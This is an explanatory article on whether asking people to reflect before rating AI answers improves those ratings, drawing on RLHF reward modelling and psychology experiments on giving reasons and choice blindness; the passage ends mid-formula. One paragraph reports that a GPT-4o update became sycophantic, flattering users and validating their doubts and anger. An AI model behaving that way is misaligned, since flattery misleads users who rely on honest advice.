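# Does prompted reflection improve or degrade people's evaluations of AI answers?

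## What does it mean to ask people to reflect before they rate an AI answer?

Companies that build AI chatbots ask people to judge the answers, and use those judgments to train new models and compare existing ones. Most people judge quickly. One remedy is to ask them to reflect first, by writing out their reasons, arguing against their first impression, or waiting. A survey can go further and measure whether an AI benefited someone by the judgment they reach on reflection, called reflective endorsement, rather than by their satisfaction in the moment. However, psychologists have found that people who wrote out their reasons sometimes made worse choices, and whether a choice counts as worse depends on the standard used to judge it.

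Suppose a user has £5,000 in savings earning 4% a year and owes £5,000 on a loan at 7%. She asks a chatbot whether to pay off the loan with the savings, and the site shows her two answers side by side. Answer A is four sentences long. It recommends paying off the loan, because over a year the interest would cost her about £350 while the savings would earn about £200. Answer B is a page long, with headings. It compliments her on saving so much, recommends keeping the money for emergencies, and falsely claims that the account will earn more than the loan costs. She has skimmed both and must now pick the better one.

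### Rating formats and raters

Her task is a pairwise comparison, which means judging which of two answers is better. Arena, a public website, uses such comparisons to rank AI models. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* tells the user to type a prompt, read the answers of two unnamed models, and vote. The user learns which models they were only after voting. Arena's *How It Works* tells users to decide "which answer best fits your needs", so each user has to work out alone whether that means the truer answer or the more pleasant one.

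In some comparisons, raters also say how much better the preferred answer is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Its raters used a six-step scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and could also mark that neither answer was valid.

Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and numerical scores both apply to one answer at a time. According to *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), thumbs ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, but one person's thumbs-up may not mean what another's does, and comparisons work far better for ordering a handful of strong candidates. In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, crowdworkers scored up to four answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the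 data and found a median gap of 52 points between the highest and lowest score in a conversation, so people used much of the scale. Scores and choices can conflict, though. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes older experiments in which people chose one option over another and then gave the rejected option the higher number.

All these formats normally collect an overall judgment, one rating or choice for the whole answer. The alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria, with the rater scoring the answer separately on each one.

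A rater here is anyone who evaluates an AI answer, and it matters who that is. The user with the loan is judging advice about her own money, while a paid rater judges advice to a stranger. Wang and colleagues drew on more than 6,400 paid raters in 77 countries and regions, who could search the web to check claims. The study required a relevant degree for science questions and software work experience for code. Such a rater would probably catch the mistake about interest in answer B, but wouldn't know whether the woman with the loan lies awake when her savings account is empty. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a useful middle case, in which paid participants compared answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories.

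### What developers do with the ratings

In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would choose. It gives each answer $y$ to a query $q$ a score $R(q,y)$, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$:

$$P(a \succ b \mid q) = \sigma\big(R(q,a) - R(q,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

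Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Developers then have the chatbot write answers, score them, and adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Human ratings are rarely the only input. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things its reward signals have to cover.

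The same formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is also used to compare finished chatbots. Arena uses it to estimate each chatbot's strength from users' votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before users see the chatbots' names count. Developers also run their own tests. OpenAI, for example, gives a candidate model to a small share of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage.

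Raters' habits carry over into models trained on their ratings. If enough people pick answers because they are long, future users will get more long answers. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on their English-language ratings and tested it on pairs in which one answer was correct and the other contained a planted error. When both answers were short, the model scored the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, that fell to 59.8%. For a reward model trained on their multilingual ratings, the drop was only from 84.7% to 78.3%, which suggests that the problem comes more from the particular ratings, or the answers they covered, than from the method.

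### Three ways to make a rater reflect

"Reflect before you rate" could mean at least three different instructions to the user with the loan.

A *reasons prompt* is an instruction to write down why one likes or dislikes something before rating it. The rater would have to list what she likes and dislikes about answers A and B. She would probably find it easiest to say that B is detailed and friendly and that A is curt. She could follow the instruction without checking the interest.

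A *deliberation prompt* is an instruction to think harder in a specific way, such as considering why one's first view may be wrong. The rater doesn't have to write anything. If she was leaning towards B, she now has to look for something wrong with it, and could find the claim about interest.

With a *delay*, she reads the answers today and rates them tomorrow, with no new facts about them in between. She may think them over or forget about them. By tomorrow she may remember only that one answer was to pay and the other was to keep the money.

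Delays, reasons prompts and deliberation prompts overlap in practice. Writing reasons takes time, so a reasons prompt also adds a short delay, and a deliberation prompt that asks for written counterarguments is partly a reasons prompt. An experiment that compares "reflection" with "no reflection" can't show which of the three caused a difference in ratings unless it separates them.

Most existing rating projects don't ask people to reflect before they rate. Wang and colleagues asked for a justification of 10 to 50 words alongside each choice, so raters may have worked out their reasons first or chosen first and then defended the choice. PRISM participants gave their reasons after the conversation, when they had already submitted their ratings, so the reasons could not have changed those ratings. The instructions in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) come close to a deliberation prompt,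 since raters see someone else's rating and explanation and must use their own judgment to agree or disagree. This invites raters to think, but it also gives them new information. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which raters failed to notice that their preferences had been swapped, and recommends that raters state explicit criteria before they commit to a choice, which is close to using a rubric.

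Here, a delay means postponing a person's first rating. This differs from asking people to review something they said earlier, as *PRISM-X* (2026) did. It went back to 530 PRISM participants, showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and asked whether it still represented their preferences.

### What would make the rating better?

Suppose the user first leans towards B, and a deliberation prompt then leads her to check the sums and switch to A. Whether her rating has improved depends on the standard of quality we check it against.

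| Standard of quality | What the check requires | Which choice comes out better |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | The opinion of financial advisers | Probably A, though advisers may disagree about how much cash she should keep |
| Agreement with a known correct answer | The interest sums | A |
| Retest agreement | Asking her again about the same two answers | Whichever she would pick again; this could be B, if she always goes for the longer answer |
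| Prediction of later behaviour | A record of what she does with the money | B, if she never touches the savings |
| Later satisfaction | Asking her in a year | A in a quiet year; perhaps B if her car breaks down and she needs the cash |

Psychologists have used more than one standard to judge whether reflection improves evaluations. In the best-known experiments on asking people to give reasons, the jam study compared people's ratings with experts' ratings, and the poster study measured how satisfied people later were with the poster they chose.

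In April 2025, before releasing an update to its GPT-4o model, OpenAI found that test users seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, but began withdrawing it within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, flattering people and validating their doubts and anger. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a noisy standard, however, because a user whose car breaks down may regret choosing it even if the choice was sensible at the time.

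Checking ratings against a known correct answer measures only how well they track correctness, even if raters were asked to consider other qualities too. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only on their ratings of code, it picked the correct program in 54.8% of the coding pairs on one benchmark, where chance would give 50%. They explain that the benchmark counts only correctness, while they had told raters to consider comments and coding style as well. On another benchmark, the same reward model had the best score of all (94.0%) on pairs where the right answer was also the longer or better formatted one, but only 52.2% where the wrong answer had that advantage. The raters had followed their instructions, so their ratings may be quite good as judgments of code that a colleague has to read, even though they are a poor test of whether the code works.

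Retest agreement is how often a rater gives the same judgment when asked again about the same material. It requires no expert or answer key, so it suits matters of taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). Choices they had first marked "much better" held in 34 of 46 cases (74%), and "slightly better" ones in 17 of 29 (59%). Ten people is a very small sample, but one would expect stronger preferences to hold more often. In an extreme case, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

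Low retest agreement is a bad sign, but high agreement is weaker evidence of good ratings than it looks, because a rater can be consistently wrong or consistently answer a different question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative and another takes to mean emotionally supportive. Both could give the same ratings again on a retest. Retest agreement can also be misleading when only one of the two ratings follows reflection. If a deliberation prompt makes the user switch from B to A, her two judgments disagree, and a simple count of agreement would treat the correction as a failure. The fair comparison is between a group that reflects both times and a group that reflects neither time.

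What people say about themselves in general terms is a weak guide to what they later choose. Before rating anything, PRISM participants stated how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them. When Chen and colleagues tried to predict held-out choices, information about the individual improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, against 1.11 points for a better model of raters in general. However, they had little data on each person, with a median of six conversations. More specific statements were a better guide, as people who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback did give less weight to length. Even so, later behaviour is a questionable test of a rating, because the user may agree that she should pay off the loan and never do it.

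### Questions of fact and questions of preference

Much of the conflict between these standards arises because the user is answering two questions with one click. The first is whether the savings will earn more than the loan costs, which has the same correct answer for anyone with her figures. The second is whether the advice suits her. That depends on how much she minds debt and how much she worries about emergencies, and she knows things about both that no expert does.

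Researchers can ask about preference and correctness separately. *Human-AI Interaction* (2026) asked students comparing two models' answers to digital circuit problems which answer they preferred overall and, separately, which model they believed had answered correctly. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) instead told raters that correctness was not the criterion and that they should judge which answer better served a described persona. Most everyday rating formats do neither, so a vote for B could mean "I believe this" or "I like this". The two judgments can also influence each other. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were.

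When ratings are about preference, outside judges do not simply replace the user. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model given the user's query, both answers and relevant personal details predicted the user's clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. It also chose the personalised answer much more often than users did. Human experts might do better, but an expert's disagreement with a user about what suits her does not show that she is wrong.

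Reflection can help users judge whether an answer is correct, because they can go back and check a sum, for example. When they judge which answer they prefer, they often have only their own reaction to check, and asking them to explain that reaction may change it.

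## What did the jam, course and poster experiments find?

The best-known evidence that explaining a reaction can change it comes from three experiments that the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues published in the early 1990s. Students rated strawberry jams, chose university courses or picked a poster to take home, and some first wrote down their reasons. Those who gave reasons agreed less with experts about jam and courses, and were less satisfied with their posters a few weeks later. However, two of the three experiments had fewer than 50 participants, and Wilson claimed much less than the popular lesson that too much thinking is bad.

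### Agreeing with experts about jam

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 college students' opinions of five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to Game Developer, a website about making video games, the ratings came from the magazine *Consumer Reports*, which had ranked 45 jams. The five in the experiment had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th.

Two psychologists, Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, show the procedure in a teaching film that restages the experiment. Each student tasted a spoonful of each jam. The reasons group then wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, supposedly just to organise their thoughts, while the control group wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. Because both groups wrote before rating the jams, a delay alone is unlikely to have caused the difference between them. The experimenter threw the notes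 in the bin. A second experimenter, who didn't know which group a student was in, then handed out a form with a scale from 1 to 9, which the students filled in alone and dropped into a covered box.

The researchers then worked out how well each student's order of preference matched the experts' order. The usual measure is a rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of jams and $d_i$ is the difference between the student's rank for jam $i$ and the experts' rank. Perfect agreement gives 1, the exact reverse order gives −1, and no relationship gives about 0. With five jams, a student who swaps the experts' first and third choices but otherwise agrees with them gets 0.6. If she swaps the first and fourth instead, she gets 0.1.

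The two imaginary students' figures are close to the actual averages, which were 0.55 for the control group and 0.11 for the reasons group, as the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks report in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. The second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so once students had written their reasons, their ratings had almost no relation to the experts' ratings.

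That is a big difference, but each group had only about 25 students, and swapping two jams can change a student's score a lot.

### Choosing courses, and two ways to choose worse

The second experiment in Wilson and Schooler's paper was much larger, with 243 students. The most detailed account outside the paper is AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a summary that anyone can edit. The students received detailed information about nine psychology courses they could really take. The "experts" were students who had already taken the courses. One group just read the information. A second group wrote down why they might or might not want to take each course. A third group stopped at every piece of information and rated whether it made them more or less likely to take the course.

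Wilson and Schooler report that both kinds of introspection led to choices that agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's choices did. The details in AcaWiki make the result for reasons look weaker. When students rated the courses, those who had evaluated every piece of information favoured the well-reviewed courses less than the control group did, but those who had given reasons did not differ significantly from the control group. The harm from giving reasons showed up only at registration. Both introspecting groups were less likely than the control group to sign up for the well-reviewed courses, though no more likely to sign up for the badly reviewed ones, and the effect was smaller for the students who gave reasons. (AcaWiki's summary needs some caution, since it also credits the jam study with a drop in later satisfaction, which seems to belong to the poster study.)

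Asking people for reasons did less damage in the larger experiment than one would expect from the jam study. But registering for a course is a real decision that affects a whole term, and it arguably matters more than a rating on a form.

Wilson and Schooler infer that the two instructions did harm in different ways. Giving reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, on which they then base their choice. A student asked why she wants a course might write that it meets at a convenient hour, because that is easy to say, and then choose by the timetable. Evaluating every attribute makes people's judgments more moderate, so they distinguish less between the options. Presumably this happens because most courses have some good points and some bad ones, and a student who considers every one will find the courses more alike than she did at first.

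Suppose a student's quick ratings rank five courses in the same order as earlier students' reviews did.

| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Course 5 | Gap between highest and lowest | Rank correlation with reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick ratings | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 1.0 |
| After attending to a poor criterion | 3 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0.1 |
| After evaluating every attribute | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.0 |

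In the second row, she is as decided as before but prefers the wrong course. In the third, she still ranks the courses correctly, but by so small a margin that a friend's remark could change the order.

If the user with the loan had to evaluate every aspect of both chatbot answers, the false claim about interest could become one point among a dozen, and she might rate the answers about equally. Scoring an AI answer on a rubric also means considering many attributes, but a rubric provides criteria for quality. The students had no such criteria and rated how each fact affected their own wish to take the course.

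### Satisfaction with a poster

Wilson came to question agreement with experts as a standard. If a shopper likes a jam that experts dislike, it is hard to say what she has lost by buying it. So in 1993, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues let people choose something for themselves and later asked whether they were happy with it (*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*).

Forty-three women studying at the University of Virginia each viewed five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and had been very popular in a pretest. The other three were humorous and had been much less popular. One was a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon, and two were photographs of cats with captions such as "Gimme a Break". The reasons group wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the control group wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated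 the posters from 1 to 9.

The experimenter then told each woman that the experiment was over and that, as a surprise, she could take a poster home. The experimenter left the room while the woman chose. The posters were rolled up with their blank sides showing, so the experimenter couldn't see which one the woman had taken. The researchers found out afterwards by counting the posters left in each bin.

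| | Control group | Reasons group |
|---|---|---|
| Average liking for the art posters (1 to 9) | 7.05 | 6.05 |
| Average liking for the humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.88 | 5.46 |
| Women who took an art poster | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Average satisfaction at follow-up (standardised) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

Women who gave reasons still liked the art posters slightly more than the humorous ones on average, but the gap shrank from 3.2 points to 0.6. The balloon cartoon's rating rose most, from 3.88 to 6.17, although only two women took it home.

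At the end of the semester, another experimenter phoned the women and reached 40 of them, 20 from each group. About 25 days had passed for most of them, and about 188 days for the few who had taken part the previous semester. Leaving those few out did not change the result. The caller asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and whether they planned to keep it over the summer. The caller also asked how much they liked it now and how much money it would take to buy it from them. To check that a woman still had her poster, the caller asked her to read out the manufacturer's name at the bottom.

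Wilson and colleagues put the answers on a common scale, with 0 as the average for all the women, and found that the reasons group was less satisfied, a statistically significant difference (p = .02). A standard conversion of the test result gives a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. But with 40 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.4, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large.

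The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. Just before choosing, the women in the reasons group rated the poster they went on to take slightly higher than the control group rated theirs, so they had not started out less keen. Adjusting for those ratings did not remove the later difference. Their ratings of the five posters also did not bunch together significantly more than the control group's. In 1991, Wilson and Schooler had also found no bunching among people who gave reasons, which supports their view that evaluating every attribute, rather than giving reasons, risks making people discriminate less between options. The drop also contrasts with older research, in which people tended to like an option more after choosing it.

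A same-day survey of these women's considered judgments would not have revealed the problem, because they still liked their posters.

### Did their first feelings return?

Wilson and colleagues explain the drop in satisfaction as a temporary change of mind. It is easier to say what is appealing about a cat poster than about a Monet, so people who have to give reasons find good things to say about the cat, adopt the opinion their reasons imply, and take the cat poster home. Once it is on the wall, they stop analysing it, go back to their usual way of looking at pictures, and wish they had taken the Monet.

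The first part of this has decent support. The women gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it. The control group's ratings suggest that women who didn't have to explain themselves somewhat disliked those posters, so the reasons were probably a poor guide to how people had felt at first. The averages were closer for the art posters, at 1.59 reasons for liking them and 1.20 for disliking them.

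An assistant then read each woman's reasons and coded how much liking they expressed. Within each woman's set of five posters, the correlation between that score and her own ratings averaged 0.93. This correlation alone doesn't show that giving reasons changed the ratings, because a woman who already liked the cat poster would also write nice things about it and rate it highly. But the researchers assigned the women to groups at random, so existing tastes are unlikely to explain why the reasons group as a whole liked the humorous posters more. Something about the prompt changed the ratings, most likely the reasons the women wrote.

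The last part, in which first feelings return and cause regret, is much weaker. If regret came from switching to a humorous poster, women who gave reasons and still took an art poster should have been about as happy as the control group, but they weren't.

| Average satisfaction at follow-up | Control group | Reasons group |
|---|---|---|
| Took an art poster | about 0.28 (19 women) | about −0.18 (14 women) |
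| Took a humorous poster | −0.17 (1 woman) | −0.45 (6 women) |

The women who gave reasons and took a humorous poster were the least satisfied, as Wilson and colleagues had predicted. But most of the gap between the reasons and control groups would remain if these six women had been as satisfied as the fourteen who gave reasons and took art posters. The reasons group's average would then have been about −0.18 instead of −0.26, still far below the control group's 0.26.

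Giving reasons did not do significantly more harm to women who took humorous posters than to those who took the other kind. But the test had little chance of detecting a difference, because it used satisfaction data from only one control woman who took a humorous poster. The women also chose their own posters, so those who took different kinds may have differed in other ways. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that their explanation needs a more direct test. Neither problem affects the main comparison between the reasons group and the control group, because women were randomly assigned to those groups.

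Their account could also cover the art posters if we assume that some women switched from one to another, such as from the Monet to the Van Gogh, and regretted it. But a simpler explanation also fits, which is that writing reasons pushes each woman's ratings up or down somewhat haphazardly. She will tend to choose a poster whose rating has just been pushed up, and she will like it less when the push wears off, whether it is an art poster or a cat poster. The women in the reasons group who took art posters had rated them higher beforehand than those in the control group (8.50 against 7.85), but ended up less satisfied. Haphazard changes would also lead fewer people to choose an art poster, because almost everyone in the control group already chose one, so few people could switch to one.

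Both explanations imply that the effect of giving reasons wears off, but they differ on whether people return to their initial feelings. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much people like the posters before they give reasons, straight afterwards, and again weeks later. Wilson and colleagues did not measure liking before asking for reasons, so they had to infer the women's initial feelings from a different group's ratings.

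### Women with more art education

Wilson and colleagues also split the women by how many art courses they had taken at school and university, but had this information for only 35 women.

| | Less art education, control | Less art education, reasons | More art education, control | More art education, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for art posters | 7.39 | 5.56 | 6.25 | 6.50 |
| Liking for humorous posters | 3.63 | 6.08 | 4.17 | 4.97 |
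| Later satisfaction | 0.21 | −0.54 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

Among women with less art education, giving reasons reversed the order of preference, making them like the humorous posters more than the art, and left them much less satisfied later. It changed little among women with more art education, whose reasons about the art posters were also more consistent. On average, 80% of the reasons each of these women gave were on the same side, for or against, compared with 65% among women with less art education.

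However, the statistical evidence is weaker than the pattern suggests. The test of whether art education changed the effect of giving reasons gave p = .10 for liking and p = .14 for later satisfaction. Wilson and colleagues report a significant result (p < .01) from a different test, which compared the women with less art education who gave reasons with the other three groups combined. That result doesn't establish that art education protects people. The test could come out significant even if giving reasons did equal harm at both levels of education, as long as women with less art education were also somewhat less satisfied in general.

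In the control group, women with less art education preferred the art posters by nearly four points and women with more by only about two, so the first group's preference had more room to shrink. Art education also made no detectable difference to which poster the women took home. It is reasonable to suspect that knowledge protects people from the effects of reflection, and Wilson had seen a similar pattern with political attitudes, but a sample of 35 women split into four groups is too small to settle the question.

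### Objections to the jam study

Newell and Shanks complain that the jam study has gained "folkloric status" as proof that thinking is bad and the unconscious is wise, and they raise several objections to that reading. Wilson and Schooler themselves concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making".

The students' ratings agreed closely with the reasons they had written, as the women's did in the poster study. Perhaps the students thought that someone might compare the two and tried to make them match. This is less likely because the experimenter threw the reasons away and the ratings were anonymous, but the students may still have wanted to be consistent in their own eyes. A wish to be consistent would explain why the ratings followed the reasons, but not why the reasons led away from the experts' opinion.

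Newell and Shanks also note that most of the students had to taste all five jams before giving reasons for any of them. By then they may have mixed up the tastes and fallen back on whatever was easiest to remember, such as how chunky a jam was. A footnote in the original paper partly supports this. In an early version of the experiment, five participants wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and they agreed more closely with the experts. Newell and Shanks say this result is suggestive at most because the group was so small.

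Poor memory may have lowered participants' agreement with the experts in the jam study, but a reasons prompt can change preferences even when people don't have to rely on memory. In the poster study, the women wrote their reasons with the posters in front of them, and their preferences still changed. People who rate AI answers usually have the answers on the screen too, so the poster study is the closer comparison in this respect.

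The harm may also be limited to things that are hard to describe. Trained tasters have words for subtle differences in jam that most students lack. Wilson and colleagues accept a limit of this kind, suggesting that people can probably explain quite well why they like a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons and most of them are the real ones. They add that their participants thought about their reasons only briefly, and that concentrating on a feeling without trying to explain it does not seem to disrupt attitudes in the same way.

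The most important objection for AI answers comes from Newell and Shanks, who write that very few studies show people making objectively worse choices after giving reasons, as opposed to choices that agree less with someone else's. None of Wilson's three experiments had a correct answer, so they are evidence only about the second of the loan user's two questions, whether the advice suits her. They don't show whether writing down her reasons would make her more or less likely to notice that the interest sums are wrong.

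### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

Web searches turn up no direct replication of the jam, course or poster experiment. One may exist in a journal that these searches miss, but if so it has had little influence on how people describe the originals. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel present the 1991 study's results in their film and report no sample of their own, so the film is not a replication, although it looks like one.

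The lack of a replication matters because surprising results from small experiments often disappear when someone repeats the experiment with more people. For example, an experiment with almost 400 participants found no support for the related claim that people choose better after a few minutes of distraction.

Of the experiments Newell and Shanks describe, one by the psychologist Nalini Ambady comes closest to a replication. In earlier work, people who watched ten-second clips of college teachers formed impressions that agreed surprisingly well with the opinions of students who had been taught by those teachers for a whole semester. Ambady then divided participants into four groups. One rated the teachers straight away, one counted backwards in nines from 1,000 while watching, one spent a minute after each clip listing reasons for their ratings, and one waited a minute before rating. The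 group that listed reasons was much less accurate than the other three, which did about equally well.

Ambady's result makes the jam study harder to dismiss as a fluke because it comes from a different researcher and a very different task. Her participants also gave their reasons after each clip instead of at the end, so they had less chance to mix up the teachers. The group that waited a minute did as well as the group that rated immediately, so the delay cannot explain why the group that gave reasons was less accurate. However, accuracy was again measured against other people's opinions, and students' opinions of a teacher may depend a good deal on first impressions.

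## Why can giving reasons distort a judgment, and for whom?

Ambady's result suggests that the reasons themselves cause the harm, but doesn't explain how. The usual explanation comes from Wilson and colleagues, who proposed it for the poster result. They proposed that people name reasons that are easy to say and sound plausible, adopt the opinion those reasons imply, and later return to their first feelings. This explanation depends on the older claim that people often like something without knowing why.

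Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people misjudge the causes of their own preferences. They have less evidence that people then change their preferences to match the reasons they gave, and very little evidence that their original preferences come back.

### Do people know why they like something?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. On their account, a person who explains why she likes something is mostly applying a general belief about what makes people like such things. She can still be right if the real cause is easy to notice and is the kind of thing people expect to matter.

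In their most famous example, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

The stockings are a poor guide to ordinary choices because the pairs were identical, so people had no good reason to prefer any of them and whatever they said about quality had to be wrong. Newell and Shanks also point out that people may have worked from left to right, switching to each new pair if it seemed as good as the last. Their choice would then have come from this rule, which the interviewer never asked about.

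Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments is harder to dismiss in this way. They gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the impact. When the researchers showed the description to students who hadn't read it, they predicted almost exactly the same effect. Students who had read the full scene therefore explained their reaction no better than students who were guessing, as you would expect if both groups relied on common sense.

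People can even mistake an effect of their judgment for its cause. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. In one version he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other he was rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students insisted that these traits had made them dislike him, and denied that disliking him had affected how they saw the traits.

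Something similar could happen with AI answers, though this is an inference from a study that used a film of a teacher. The user with the loan may like answer B because it compliments her, and so find it clearer and more thorough. She may then give clarity and thoroughness as her reasons for liking it.

Asking people directly about a suspected cause may not help. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students gave other reasons for these answers, such as that their mothers used Tide. When the researchers asked outright about the word pairs, about a third of students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students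 who reported one was more than twice the number probably influenced. Raters could be equally unreliable when a survey asks them whether an answer's length swayed them.

Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about themselves. They add that the attempt mostly failed, because their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Even so, a handful of chosen situations can't show how often people misjudge their reasons in general. If the user rejects answer B because she spotted the false claim about interest, she can probably report that reason correctly, because it is conspicuous and plausible.

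### Explaining a choice one never made

The stocking experiment showed that shoppers as a group were wrong about their reasons, but it couldn't test any individual shopper's reasons. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that no experimental programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, even though their paper was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness. They proposed to continue it using a conjuring trick.

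Johansson, Hall and colleagues first used this trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even including swaps they reported noticing only afterwards. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

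People who missed a swap explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Some gave reasons that could not have caused the original choice, such as a woman's dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others praised something that only the original face had, such as a smile, so they had kept some trace of their real preference. Many reasons were too general to fit one face more than the other. Independent judges, who didn't know which explanations followed a swap, found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between those explanations and the rest.

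Participants had two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked to choose. Those with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but still no more than 27% at the time, even when the two faces were quite different.

Strangers' faces may be too unimportant to remember, so *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) tested jams and teas instead, with 180 shoppers at a stall in a Swedish supermarket. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a different product in each half, so an experimenter could swap the products by secretly turning it over. After comparing the products, shoppers again sampled what they believed was their favourite and explained why they preferred it.

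Shoppers noticed about a third of the swaps, counting cases where they only remarked that the product tasted or smelled different the second time. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they noticed no more than half. Shoppers who missed a swap were about as confident in their choice as those whose jars weren't swapped, and average confidence was 8 out of 10 overall. Expecting to take the chosen product home as a gift didn't make shoppers more likely to notice a swap. For tea, the detection rate was 19.6% among those who expected the gift, compared with 46.3% among the others. For jam, the gift made no difference.

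According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews after the face experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* also reports that many people still miss swaps in studies that take attention, engagement and social pressure into account. In the experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, raters failed to notice that their preferences had been swapped, which suggests that people who judge AI answers can miss swaps too. Developers therefore can't assume that a rater's explanation describes what caused the rating, even when it is confident and specific.

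Forgetting is a more serious alternative explanation. *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, Dewey's review of Newell and Shanks's book *Open Minded*, describes their view that people can often report a mental process at first, but that the memory quickly fades or becomes distorted. If so, the shopper may have known why she liked the first jam when she chose it, but forgotten by the time she had to explain. A rater who gives her reasons with both answers still on the screen would be in a better position to report them accurately. Dewey finds much of the case persuasive, but thinks it has an unfair advantage, because one experiment in which people report a process correctly is enough to show that they can, while it would take many experiments under different conditions to show that they can't.

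Choice blindness also supports only part of Wilson's explanation, because participants gave their reasons after choosing, when those reasons could no longer affect the choice. However, people's mistakes about their own choices can affect their later choices. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people very confidently rejected an outcome they wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action, and that the mistake changed their later preferences.

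### How reasons can reverse a ranking

False reasons do harm mainly by changing people's opinions. The poster study is good evidence that this happens, and people may not notice the change. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970) in which people wrote essays against their own views and then moved towards the position they had argued. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new views. A control group remembered its earlier views accurately. Writing a one-sided essay isn't the same as giving reasons, but if the two affect people in the same way, there is little point in asking raters whether a reasons prompt changed their minds.

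One way to describe the change is that reasons alter how much each quality of an answer counts. Suppose a rater considers only how well an answer fits the user's need, $f$, and how well it is presented, $p$. She gives fit a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and presentation gets the rest:

$$S = wf + (1-w)p$$

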